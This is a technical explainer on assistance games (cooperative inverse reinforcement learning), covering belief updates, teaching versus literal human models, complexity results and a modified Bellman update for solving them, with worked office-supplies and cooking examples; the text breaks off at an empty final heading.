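# Scaling interactive value inference between humans and robots

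## What the robot and the person each know, and how they learn from each other

In interactive value inference, a robot works out what a person wants, and the person works out what the robot is pursuing, while both act in the same setting. Researchers in this area use "robot" for any artificial agent, whether an arm at a kitchen counter or a program that helps someone build a house in a video game. The work spans human-robot interaction and AI safety, where it falls under value alignment, the problem of getting a machine to pursue what its users actually want. Most of the definitions date from the 2010s. Their inventors tested them on "tabular" problems, which have so few states and possible goals that a computer can list every combination and store a value for each. Few of the tasks people want help with are that small, so anyone who builds such a robot has to find out which parts of the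 method still work on larger problems.

### Watching, and why it is not enough

The method grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and an algorithm looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. In IRL, the algorithm instead starts with a record of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that this behaviour maximises. Many reward functions usually fit (one that assigns the same number to everything fits any behaviour), so the algorithm also needs a way to choose among them.

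*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) finds two flaws in having a robot watch a person, learn her reward function and act on it. A robot that learned from watching someone in the morning that she wants coffee would then try to get coffee for itself. This flaw is easy to repair by defining the robot's objective as maximizing the person's reward. The second flaw is more fundamental. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person does the task as efficiently as she can, as if nobody were watching, but an efficient demonstration teaches the task poorly. It never shows where the spare coffee beans are or what to do about a pot left on the hot plate. The robot also cannot ask what a button does or try the machine itself.

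When the person and the robot both act, each of the person's actions changes both the world and the robot's estimate of what she wants. The robot can start helping before it is sure, and can choose actions partly to learn from her response.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this situation into a formal game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). The more common name now is assistance game. It has these parts:

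$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

Their own toy example, in which a robot helps a person make office supplies, gives each part a concrete value.

| Part | Meaning | In the office-supplies game |
|---|---|---|
| S | states of the world | paperclips owned, staples owned, round number |
| Aᴴ | the person's actions, as (paperclips, staples) | (0, 2), (1, 1) or (2, 0) |
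| Aᴿ | the robot's actions, in the same form | (0, 90), (50, 50) or (90, 0) |
| T | probabilities of the next state, given the state and both actions | the new items join the stock; only the person's action counts in round one, only the robot's in round two |
| Θ | the possible reward parameters θ | any number from 0 to 1: how much she values paperclips relative to staples |
| R | the reward that both receive | θ × paperclips + (1 − θ) × staples |
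| P₀ | the prior: starting probabilities of the state and θ | no stock; every θ equally likely |
| γ | the discount on later rewards | 1, so round two counts in full |

The game begins with a state and a value of θ drawn from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the person sees θ. At each step, both see the current state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from what a player has seen so far, and a solution to the game is the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward. A solution can include teaching and learning even though the reward has no bonus for either, because a robot that knows θ earns more reward for both players.

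θ need not be a single number. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft, let θ be the complete plan of a house, and suggest that in a programming task it could be the tests that the finished code must pass.

Several assumptions in the definition are stronger than they look. The person must know her own θ, which *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) relaxes by studying a person who is still learning what she likes. θ must also stay fixed. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows it to change from round to round, as long as nothing that happens in the game influences those changes. Papers also differ on who moves first. In the 2016 game the two players act at the same time, while in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) the robot sees the person's action before choosing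 its own. The order changes what a policy can respond to, so it matters when comparing two methods.

### The belief, and how one action changes it

The robot keeps a probability distribution over θ, its belief. To update the belief it needs a likelihood, meaning an estimate of how probable each of her actions would be under each value of θ. The usual choice is to treat her as Boltzmann-rational:

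$$\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta))}$$

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s while θ is what she wants. Better actions are likelier but never certain. The constant β sets how much likelier: at zero she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect choice. Bayes' rule then turns the old belief b into a new one:

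$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

A simplified version of the office game illustrates the rule. Suppose θ can only be 0.2 (she prefers staples) or 0.8 (she prefers paperclips), and the robot initially considers both equally likely. She makes two staples. That action is worth 1.6 to someone with θ = 0.2 and 0.4 to someone with θ = 0.8. If the robot assumes β = 1 and counts only the value of her own items, its belief in θ = 0.2 rises from 50% to about 77%. With β = 5, the same two staples raise it to about 99.8%. The robot becomes more confident because a higher β assumes that she makes fewer mistakes, and that assumption matters a lot when a real person is careless.

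Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a likelihood without noise in the full game. Suppose that the person makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips above that. A robot that sees two staples rules out every θ of 1/3 or more. Its belief is then uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. It will learn nothing more before the game ends, and the reward is linear in θ, so it should act as though θ were 1/6. Ninety staples then have an expected reward of 75, against 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for ninety paperclips.

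### Why the expert is not the best teacher

The person can also choose her policy. An expert, in the sense that IRL assumes, maximises her own immediate reward, so she makes two staples when θ is below 0.5, two paperclips when it is above, and one of each only when it is exactly 0.5. If θ is 0.49, the expert makes two staples and earns 1.02. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5, uses the mean of 0.25, and makes ninety staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have earned 1.00 in the first round, 0.02 less, but the robot would then have made fifty of each, worth 50.

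Two staples followed by ninety more are worth 92(1 − θ), and the mixed choice followed by the mixed batch is worth 51. The mixed choice is therefore better whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554, which matches the optimal solution given by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The expert makes this informative choice only when θ is exactly 0.5.

They state the result in terms of best responses, where a player's best response is the policy that earns the most reward given the other player's fixed policy. If the person behaves like an expert, the robot's best response is to run IRL. Once the robot runs IRL, however, the person's best response is not, in general, to keep behaving like an expert. A designer who builds for expert demonstrations should therefore expect experienced users to depart from them.

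The same team tested the effect on a simulated navigation task. A simulated person steered a robot around a grid for the first half of each episode, then the robot started from a random spot and drove itself. Over 500 random reward functions, demonstrations chosen to teach beat expert ones on all three measures, including regret, the reward lost through not knowing θ. On two of the measures, the advantage was smaller with ten features (the measured properties from which the reward is computed) than with three. This is an early sign that teaching gets harder as θ covers more features, although an algorithm, rather than a person, generated all the demonstrations.

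### Literal, pedagogic and pragmatic

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates the terms for these behaviours with a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. A literal person simply heads for her destination, and if grass is allowed she is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement. A pedagogic person chooses actions partly to teach the robot, so if grass is allowed she deliberately walks on it. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes she is literal, lowers its probability that grass is allowed to one third. A pragmatic robot assumes she is teaching and concludes that grass is forbidden, which is correct if she is pedagogic but overconfident if she is literal.

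The literal and pragmatic versions differ mathematically in Q. For a literal robot, Q is what the action is worth to someone acting alone. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), Q also depends on the robot's current belief, because a better-informed robot will be more useful later. This can lead to an endless regress, with the person reasoning about the robot's belief, the robot reasoning about her picture of that belief, and so on. Fisac and colleagues look for a point at which her way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them agree, while Milli and Dragan's pragmatic robot stops after one round. More than one such agreement may be possible. If a blue button can mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", either reading works as long as both parties hold to it, and a new user cannot tell from the game itself which one the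 robot has adopted.

### When the person becomes part of the environment

Most attempts to build an assistant start by simplifying this two-sided problem. The standard tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of one agent that acts over many steps without seeing the whole state. It has states, actions, observations, a reward, a discount, and probabilities for how the state changes and what the agent observes. The agent keeps a belief over the hidden part of the state and uses it to plan.

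In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) use a cooking task to show how a two-player game can become a POMDP. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and does not say which. If she picks each ingredient based only on her recipe and what is already on the counter, her policy is fixed, and the robot can treat her as part of an environment with known transition probabilities. The recipe is the hidden part of the state, and her actions are the observations. Laidlaw and colleagues credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with the general result that finding the best response to a fixed human policy is the same task as solving a single-agent POMDP.

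*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) built this simplification into its definition of the problem two years before the CIRL paper. Its hidden-goal Markov decision process treats the person's policy as fixed, like the states and transition probabilities, and that policy need not be good. The assistant updates its probabilities over the person's goals by Bayes' rule, starting from a Boltzmann model of her. Fern and colleagues tested it with twelve computer science students. In a simulated kitchen with eight recipes, the assistant cut the number of actions by 54% to 64%, depending on how it chose its help, compared with the fewest a person could have needed alone.

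The reduction to a POMDP assumes that the person's policy is fixed in advance, so she cannot decide to teach. If she adapts to what the robot seems to believe, as a pedagogic person does, the probabilities in the POMDP change with the robot's own plans, and the reduction fails.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different reduction, which keeps the person's teaching. They imagine a coordinator that, at each step, gives the robot an action and the person a complete rule, such as "bread if you want a sandwich, tomatoes if you want soup". Solving the coordinator's POMDP yields both policies. The reduction also shows that an optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and the robot's belief. But people do not follow rules that a computer has worked out for them, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that programming both players this way is infeasible. Laidlaw and colleagues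 also drop the robot's belief from the person's policy, citing the 2016 paper for support. That paper's result keeps the belief, so dropping it is better understood as a modelling choice, one that rules out a person who adjusts her teaching to what the robot has already learned.

### The person's view of the robot

So far the robot has been guessing about the person, but the person is also guessing about the robot. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) models the person as having a belief about the robot's reward parameters, which the robot's movements change whether or not anyone planned it. In an example from *Here's What I've Learned* (2021), someone who sees a robot arm move straight towards a cup will assume that it is reaching for the cup.

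A robot can therefore choose movements or questions that show what it has learned, and it can add words or visual displays. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) points out that without any such signal, people cannot tell what their robot has inferred or whether it is confused. This also affects the robot's learning, because a person who does not know what the robot has misunderstood cannot choose the action that would correct it.

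### What grows

Several quantities determine how hard all this is on a given problem. One is the number of states. A doorman game in the study by Fern and colleagues had 245, whereas the Minecraft world of Laidlaw and colleagues is a grid of 1,100 cells that can each hold any of ten block types. Another is the number of actions, which ranges from three for each player in the office game to more than 20,000 in Minecraft. The number of possible goals also matters, because the sum in Bayes' rule above runs over every one of them. Laidlaw and colleagues count fewer than 20 goals in earlier assistance games and about 10⁴⁰⁰ in theirs. Difficulty also depends on the horizon, the number of steps the robot has to plan across. The office game lasts two steps, while a simulated person building a Minecraft house alone places or breaks about 200 blocks.

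The last quantity is the number of demonstrations, corrections and answers that the robot needs from people. Faster computers don't reduce the effort people need to provide them. Fern and colleagues ran trials with twelve students, but switched to simulated users to test deeper planning because human trials took too much effort.

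## Measuring how large the problem is

Before choosing a method, a designer can estimate with a few multiplications whether an exact solver could solve an assistance game. The estimate needs the number of states, the number of actions available to each player, and the number of possible values of θ. It also depends on what each player knows, because private information greatly increases the computation needed to solve cooperative games.

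### Why private information costs so much

The general model for such games is the decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP), which extends the POMDP to several agents with one shared reward. At each step, every agent receives its own observation, which the others may not see, and must act on its own observations alone. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) gives the example of two robots pushing a box, which they can't do while communicating.

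The decision problem is whether a given Dec-POMDP has a set of policies that earns at least a target reward in a fixed number of steps. With two or more agents, and fewer steps than states, this problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and "complete" means the problem is among the hardest in that class. Provably, no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

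The proof turns a tiling puzzle into a game. Two agents each see the position of one square on a board and pick a tile for it, without knowing which square the other saw. They avoid a penalty on every possible pair of squares only if both follow the same valid tiling of the entire board. For a board 1,024 squares wide, the game lasts 40 steps, but the agents' policies have to cover more than a million squares.

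A single agent in a POMDP can compress everything it has seen into one belief. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out that Dec-POMDPs generally don't allow this. An agent also has to consider what the others might have seen. If each of two agents gets one of four private readings per step, each has about a million possible histories after ten steps, which makes about a trillion pairs.

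### Why an assistance game is easier

In an assistance game, both players see the state and each other's actions. The only private information is θ, which the person learns at the start and which never changes. The tiling construction doesn't work here because the robot has no private information.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this fact to prove that their coordinator's POMDP needs only |S|·|Θ| hidden states. For a general Dec-POMDP, the hidden state would also have to include each player's history of observations.

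This number is small in the cooking task from the previous section. At each step the person and the robot each add one unit of bread, meat or tomato, or do nothing. In two steps they can add at most four units, which allows 35 combinations of ingredients on the counter. The coordinator's problem therefore has 70 hidden states with two recipes and 350 with ten.

### The cost that remains

The coordinator's actions grow much faster. Each one contains an action for the robot and a complete rule for the person, which assigns one of her actions to every possible θ. The number of such pairs is

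$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

With two recipes, a rule picks one of four actions for the sandwich and one of four for the soup, so there are 16 possible rules. Each can be paired with any of the robot's four actions, for a total of 64 pairs.

| Recipes | Hidden states (two-step game) | Rules for the person | Joint actions for the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 105 | 64 | 256 |
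| 4 | 140 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 350 | 1,048,576 | 4,194,304 |

Malik and colleagues timed a standard exact solver on a smaller version with two ingredients, which gave each player three actions. With two recipes (27 joint actions), the solver took 4.4 seconds. With three (81 joint actions), it took 394.5 seconds, and with four it used up the machine's 16 GB of memory. When they kept the number of recipes fixed and added a third ingredient, the solver did not finish within two hours.

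The time rose 89-fold when the number of joint actions merely tripled. An exact solver has to compare whole conditional plans, and a plan consists of a first action followed by a further plan for each thing the person might do next. If there are N plans of a given length, the number that are one step longer is

$$N' = |A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R| \cdot N^{|A^H|}$$

In the two-recipe game with four actions each, that gives 64 one-step plans, about 1.1 billion two-step plans and about 10³⁸ three-step plans. Solvers discard plans that cannot be best under any belief, so they never hold all of these at once. Still, the count explains why they can fail to solve a game that looks tiny.

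Either of two changes removes the person's rules from the count, leaving only |Aᴿ| actions. The designer can fix the person's policy in advance, but then she can't adapt her teaching to the robot's belief. Alternatively, the designer can use the modified Bellman update of Malik and colleagues, which computes her best reply during planning. Without either change, exact solution is realistic only for two or three goals and a handful of actions.

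A continuous θ makes the count infinite, so the designer has to divide θ into levels or find some structure to exploit. Even with levels, the count grows quickly with the number of feature weights. At ten levels per weight, three weights give 1,000 values of θ, and ten weights give ten billion. The Minecraft game of Laidlaw and colleagues has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, so nobody could write down even one rule for it.

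### What the hardness theorems cover

The reduction produces a POMDP, and POMDPs are also hard to solve. The standard results are in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) and *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003). Fern and colleagues added a result for hidden-goal problems, in which the person follows a fixed policy. The table and the discussion after it use three more complexity classes, P, NP and PSPACE. A computer can solve problems in P in polynomial time and can check proposed solutions to problems in NP in polynomial time. It can solve problems in PSPACE with a polynomial amount of memory, but may need exponential time.

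| Problem | Conditions | Difficulty | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully visible state (MDP) | finite horizon, or infinite horizon with discounted or average cost | P-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| POMDP | fewer steps than states | PSPACE-complete | Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis |
| POMDP | infinite horizon; discounted, undiscounted or average reward | undecidable | Madani and colleagues |
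| Hidden-goal problem | deterministic world; number of steps at most proportional to the size of the problem's description | PSPACE-complete | Fern and colleagues |
| Dec-POMDP | two or more agents, fewer steps than states | NEXP-complete | Bernstein and colleagues |

Planning in advance probably doesn't get around the POMDP result. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that, even after unlimited computation beforehand, most likely no robot could carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while running.

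"Undecidable" means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case, however long it runs. The question here is whether some policy reaches a given value. The result matters less for robots than it may seem to, because most robot tasks end, and when they don't, a discount lets the designer cut off the distant future with little error. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step 200 adds less than 0.001 to the total. Madani and colleagues extend the undecidability result to approximate solutions, but only for undiscounted objectives.

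The hidden-goal result is more surprising. The problem is just as hard when the world is deterministic, because the person can still act randomly. For general POMDPs in which nothing is random, the same question is only NP-complete.

In the proof, each possible goal is one clause of a logical formula, such as "x is true or y is false". The person and the assistant take turns setting the variables. The person chooses her values at random, and the assistant gets a reward of 1 if her secret clause comes out true. The assistant can guarantee this reward only if it can make every clause true whatever values she chooses, and deciding whether it can do this is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

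### Applying a worst-case result to a real task

In that construction, the person's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until the episode is over. Fern and colleagues call such cases "quite pathological" compared with realistic assistance, where someone who walks towards the kitchen has already revealed a good deal about her goal. PSPACE-completeness means that no fast algorithm is likely to handle every hidden-goal problem, but it doesn't determine how long any particular problem will take.

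Fern and colleagues looked for conditions that make the problem easier. In their helper-action problem, the assistant offers help with one specific action before each of the person's moves, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. She accepts if the action suits her goal, and otherwise ignores the offer without penalty. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete when the world is random. Minimising the worst-case number of refused offers is NP-complete in a deterministic world where she has at most a constant number of acceptable actions at each point, and is in P if she has only one.

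Only some kinds of structure make the problem easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) examines a restricted type of Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the state. Giving the agents a goal to reach leaves the problem NEXP-complete. If neither agent's actions affect what happens to the other or what the other sees, the problem becomes NP-complete. Few assistance tasks meet that condition, since the robot is there to change the person's situation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a more relevant case, in which both players can work out the same unambiguous match between goals and actions. The person's first action then reveals θ, so an approximation that assumes certainty after one step becomes exact.

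The theorems also concern exactly optimal policies, and a robot may do well with a suboptimal one. In the helper-action problem, a simple rule that looks only one offer ahead has a strong guarantee, even though finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete. That guarantee doesn't extend to assistance games in general, where *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* shows that guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reward is NP-hard.

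Even for a problem in an easy complexity class, a polynomial-time algorithm may be far too slow, because these results measure difficulty against the size of a description that lists every state. A kitchen with ten objects that can each be in ten places already has ten billion states.

### Planning time, memory for the belief, and evidence

"The problem is too big" can refer to three separate limits, and each needs a different remedy.

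Planning time is how long it takes to work out what to do. Planning also uses memory, in addition to the memory that stores the robot's belief. Malik and colleagues' solver filled 16 GB of memory on a problem with four recipes, even though the robot's belief was only four probabilities. The plans took up the space, so a more compact belief would have made no difference.

If the robot stores its belief as a list, it needs one number for each possible value of θ. Ten feature weights at ten levels each would require ten billion numbers, or about 80 GB at eight bytes per number, even if the robot planned only one step ahead. A faster planner wouldn't reduce this memory use, so the designer needs a more compact way to represent the belief.

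The third limit is how much the person's behaviour reveals. The office-supplies game is simple enough to plan by hand, but the person acts only once before the robot takes over. Even if she picks two staples to teach the robot, it learns only that θ is below 41/92, or about 0.446, and more computing power cannot narrow that range.

If the robot learns only from the human's actions, k actions can distinguish at most |Aᴴ|ᵏ goals, which sets a lower bound on how many it must observe. With four possible actions, one action is too few to identify which of ten recipes she wants, and two are enough only if she follows a code that gives each recipe a different sequence. The robot needs to observe more actions if she sometimes makes mistakes. In the two-value office example with β = 1, she would have to choose two staples four times in a row before the robot's belief passed 99%.

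Fern and colleagues also give an upper bound for their helper-action problem. Their assistant always offers the action that suits the remaining goals with the largest total prior probability. If the person does something else instead, that rules out at least half of the remaining probability. If all goals start equally likely, the assistant therefore makes at most log₂|G| wrong offers, where |G| is the number of goals, so at most ten for 1,024 goals. If they start with unequal probabilities, the expected number of wrong offers is at most the entropy of the prior, which measures the assistant's initial uncertainty.

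The bound is encouraging because doubling the number of goals adds only one possible mistake. But it assumes that the person never refuses suitable help and never does something unsuited to her goal. A single slip could eliminate her true goal, and the rule cannot restore it.

### When more evidence does not help

Sometimes the robot cannot identify θ. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows that, even with infinite data, several reward functions can fit both demonstrations and comparisons of behaviour equally well.

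*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons why a robot can't identify a person's reward from her behaviour when she acts optimally. First, a constant reward fits any behaviour. Second, multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Third, two rewards that differ in substance may still make the same actions optimal in the setting where the robot watches her.

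*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the problem in general terms, using a function f that turns a reward into the behaviour the robot sees. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group if f(R₁) = f(R₂). Even with infinite data, the robot can identify only the group, not the true reward within it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes the same groups by the changes to a reward that leave the behaviour unchanged.

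For a Boltzmann-rational person, one such change is to assign a number Φ(s) to every state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In a task without a fixed end, with bounded Φ and γ below 1, the discounted added terms sum to −Φ(s) along any path starting at s. Q(s, a) therefore falls by Φ(s) for every action a, so the formula for her choices gives the same action probabilities.

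That ambiguity is harmless because the same robot behaviour is best under both rewards, but the office game contains a harmful one. An expert makes two paperclips in every round whether θ is 0.52 or 0.9. If θ is 0.9, the robot should make ninety paperclips. If θ is 0.52, it should make fifty paperclips and fifty staples, which are worth 50 to her, while ninety paperclips are worth only 46.8.

Her mistakes can help the robot here. With β = 1, she would choose two paperclips about 61% of the time if θ were 0.9 and about 35% of the time if it were 0.52, so a robot that saw enough of her choices could tell the two apart, but only if it knew β. Her choice probabilities in this game depend only on β(2θ − 1), so a careless person with a strong preference (β = 1, θ = 0.9) behaves the same as a careful person with a weak one (β = 20, θ = 0.52), because the expression equals 0.8 for both.

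A designer can check for this before recruiting anyone, by computing the human model's action probabilities for each θ value and looking for pairs of values that give the same probabilities in every state. If the robot's best behaviour is the same for both values, the match doesn't matter. If it differs, the person needs a different choice that distinguishes the two values. In the office game, the robot could ask whether she would rather have ninety paperclips or fifty of each. An expert with θ = 0.9 would choose the paperclips, and one with θ = 0.52 would choose the mixed batch.

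## Solving the game when the possible goals can be listed

An ordinary solver runs out of memory with four recipes, mostly because it searches over every rule the person might follow. The update that Malik and colleagues published in 2018 removes that search and still finds the optimal solution. However, it requires a complete list of goals.

### Plans that react to the person

The solver works with conditional plans like those in the previous section. In the cooking task, one such plan is "make meat now, then make tomatoes if she made bread, or make bread if she did anything else".

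The plan refers to her actions and never to the robot's belief. This is convenient because, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out, how the belief changes depends on her whole policy, not only on the action the robot sees, and the solver doesn't have that policy until it has solved the game.

Each plan has an α-vector, a list with one number for every hidden state. The number is the total reward to expect from following the plan if that state is the true one. In the cooking task with two recipes, the list has two entries for each possible counter. The value of plan σ under belief b is the average of these entries, weighted by the belief:

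$$V_\sigma(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,\alpha_\sigma(s)$$

With two recipes, this makes each plan a straight line on a graph whose horizontal axis is the probability that she wants a sandwich. The highest line at each probability gives the best achievable value, and the solver can discard any plan whose line is never the highest. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (Pineau, Gordon and Thrun, 2011) describes the general case, where the lines become flat surfaces in as many dimensions as there are states.

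Value iteration builds the α-vectors backwards from the last step. The ordinary Bellman update computes the vector of a longer plan from the vectors of its continuations. If the plan starts with action a and continues with plan v(z) after observation z, then

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \sum_{z} P(s', z \mid s, a)\, \alpha_{v(z)}(s')$$

In the coordinator's POMDP, *z* is the person's action and *a* includes a rule for her, so the solver has to repeat the calculation for every possible rule.

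### Computing her reply instead of searching for it

Malik and colleagues noticed that the solver already has what it needs to work out her reply. While it evaluates a plan, it knows how the robot would respond to each of her actions, and she knows θ. Her action aᴴ is therefore worth

$$Q_H(s, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

A rational person takes the action with the highest value, so the update becomes

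$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

Their first theorem is that value iteration with this update finds an optimal policy for any CIRL game. This works because a rule for the person is one choice for the sandwich and a separate choice for the soup. Under any belief, the value of the plan is a weighted sum with one term per recipe, and each of her choices affects only its own term. Picking the best action for each recipe separately therefore gives the best rule.

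With ten recipes and four actions, the solver compares 40 numbers at each counter state instead of checking more than a million rules. The second theorem shows that this reduces the time and memory needed for each step of value iteration by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|.

The shortcut depends on the person having full information. If the robot had a private sensor, its next action could depend on a reading she hadn't seen, and she could no longer calculate the value of each of her actions.

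### One backup by hand

In the two-step game, the goal is either the sandwich (two bread, one meat) or the soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes). Having exactly the right dish at the end earns a reward of 1, with no discount. We evaluate the plan above, in which the robot makes meat now, then makes tomatoes if she made bread and bread otherwise.

| Her first action | Counter after step one | Robot's next action | Value if she wants a sandwich | Value if she wants soup |
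|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 meat | bread | 1 | 0 |
| bread | 1 meat, 1 bread | tomatoes | 0 | 1 |
| tomatoes | 1 meat, 1 tomatoes | bread | 0 | 1 |
| meat | 2 meat | bread | 0 | 0 |

The values come from the α-vectors of the one-step plans and hold if she makes the best last move. In the top row, for example, the robot adds one bread and she adds the other. The update takes the largest number in each value column, so the plan's α-vector at the empty counter is (1, 1).

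Under this plan, she must wait at first if she wants a sandwich. Malik and colleagues found the same behaviour in their optimal solution, where the robot starts with meat and she makes tomatoes if she wants soup but waits if she wants a sandwich. They call the waiting pure signalling because it would only delay someone cooking alone.

If one branch changes so that the robot makes bread after she makes bread, the α-vector is still (1, 1), but she can now start a sandwich with either bread or nothing. The robot no longer needs to learn anything, because it makes meat and bread, which both dishes contain, and she adds the rest. The two plans score the same under a solver that assumes a perfect partner, but a designer has reason to prefer the new one. A new user who wants a sandwich will probably start with bread, and under the original plan the robot would then make tomatoes and spoil the sandwich.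 When solutions tie, it is therefore worth checking which one the solver has returned.

### Allowing for mistakes

For a person who doesn't always take the best action, Malik and colleagues replace the maximum with an average over her action probabilities:

$$\alpha_\sigma(s) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid Q_H) \sum_{s'} T(s, a^H, a^R, s')\, \alpha_{v(a^H)}(s')$$

The condition is that the person's policy depends only on her action values. A Boltzmann-rational person meets it, and so does someone who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Someone who acts from habit doesn't meet it unless the designer can express the habit as a reward. In one follow-up experiment, a simulated person earned a reward of 0.25 each time she waited, which gave her a bias towards waiting.

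The solver computes Q from the robot's actual plan, so it also assumes that the person always predicts the robot's next action correctly, even when they choose their own action badly. Someone using the robot for the first time will make mistakes in both predicting and choosing.

Mistakes also break the ties in the two-step game. With β = 5, each of the two plans that open with meat is worth about 0.97 for one dish and 0.96 for the other. Opening with bread can give 0.97 for both. If she also makes bread, she and the robot can still finish a sandwich, whereas two portions of meat ruin both dishes. With β = 1, the same bread plan is worth only 0.29.

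The optimality theorem doesn't automatically extend to a Boltzmann-rational person, because its proof assumes that she takes the best action. Suppose that, with β = 5, she chooses between a good action worth 1 and a mistake worth 0. Her expected reward is 0.993. If the robot learns to partly recover from the mistake, so that it is worth 0.2, her expected reward drops to 0.986, because she makes the mistake more often when it loses less reward. A solver that keeps only the higher-value continuation after the mistake would therefore discard the better plan. The effect is small in this example, but it means that combining the noisy update with standard pruning isn't guaranteed to give an exactly optimal result.

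### Three solvers, with and without the change

Malik and colleagues used the update in an exact solver and two approximate ones. Point-based value iteration (PBVI) simulates the game to collect a sample of beliefs and plans only for those. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that such methods keep at most one α-vector per sampled belief, so the time for each iteration grows polynomially instead of exponentially.

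POMCP, the other approximate solver, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plans by simulating many action sequences and exploring the ones that look promising further. In each simulation, the adapted version draws a θ from the robot's belief and picks the person's action using a running estimate of the value of each of her actions under that θ. With enough exploration, the estimates converge to the true values.

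| Solver | Problem | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 ingredients, 3 recipes | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| Exact | 2 ingredients, 6 recipes | failed | 0.31 seconds |
| Exact | 3 ingredients | unfinished after 2 hours | 5 seconds |
| PBVI, 1 hour | 5 ingredients | value 0 | value 0.9025 |
| PBVI, 1 hour | 4 recipes | value 0.451 | value 0.679 |
| POMCP, 30,000 samples | 4 ingredients, 4 recipes | value 0.429 ± 0.183 | value 0.631 ± 0.221 |

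The maximum value is 0.9025, or 0.95², which is the value of a reward of 1 two steps ahead at a discount of 0.95. PBVI with the modified update also reached this maximum with six and seven ingredients. With four recipes, the standard version reached 0.451, half the maximum, as if its plan worked for two of the four recipes. The modified version reached about three quarters of the maximum. It is unclear whether an hour was too short to find a better plan for that game or no better plan exists.

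The POMCP results are less clear-cut with four recipes, where the reported spreads overlap. The methods' results separate more as the number of actions grows. With two recipes, standard POMCP did poorly beyond four ingredients, and only the adapted version solved the games with six and seven. A third method, FV-POMCP, was designed for teams whose members can all see one another's behaviour. It did better than standard POMCP, but its values varied a lot.

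One of the solved cooking games had about 10¹⁰ states. A second task, in which a person and a Mars rover take turns steering the rover towards rocks, had far fewer, since its 5 × 5 grid and four rocks give only 400 combinations of position and collected rocks. Yet both unmodified solvers filled 16 GB of memory almost immediately once the rover could take more than one step per turn, because every route counts as a separate action. The adapted solver solved the version with two steps per turn within two hours. For this family of methods, the number of actions is a better guide to difficulty than the number of states.

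### Does the person have to teach?

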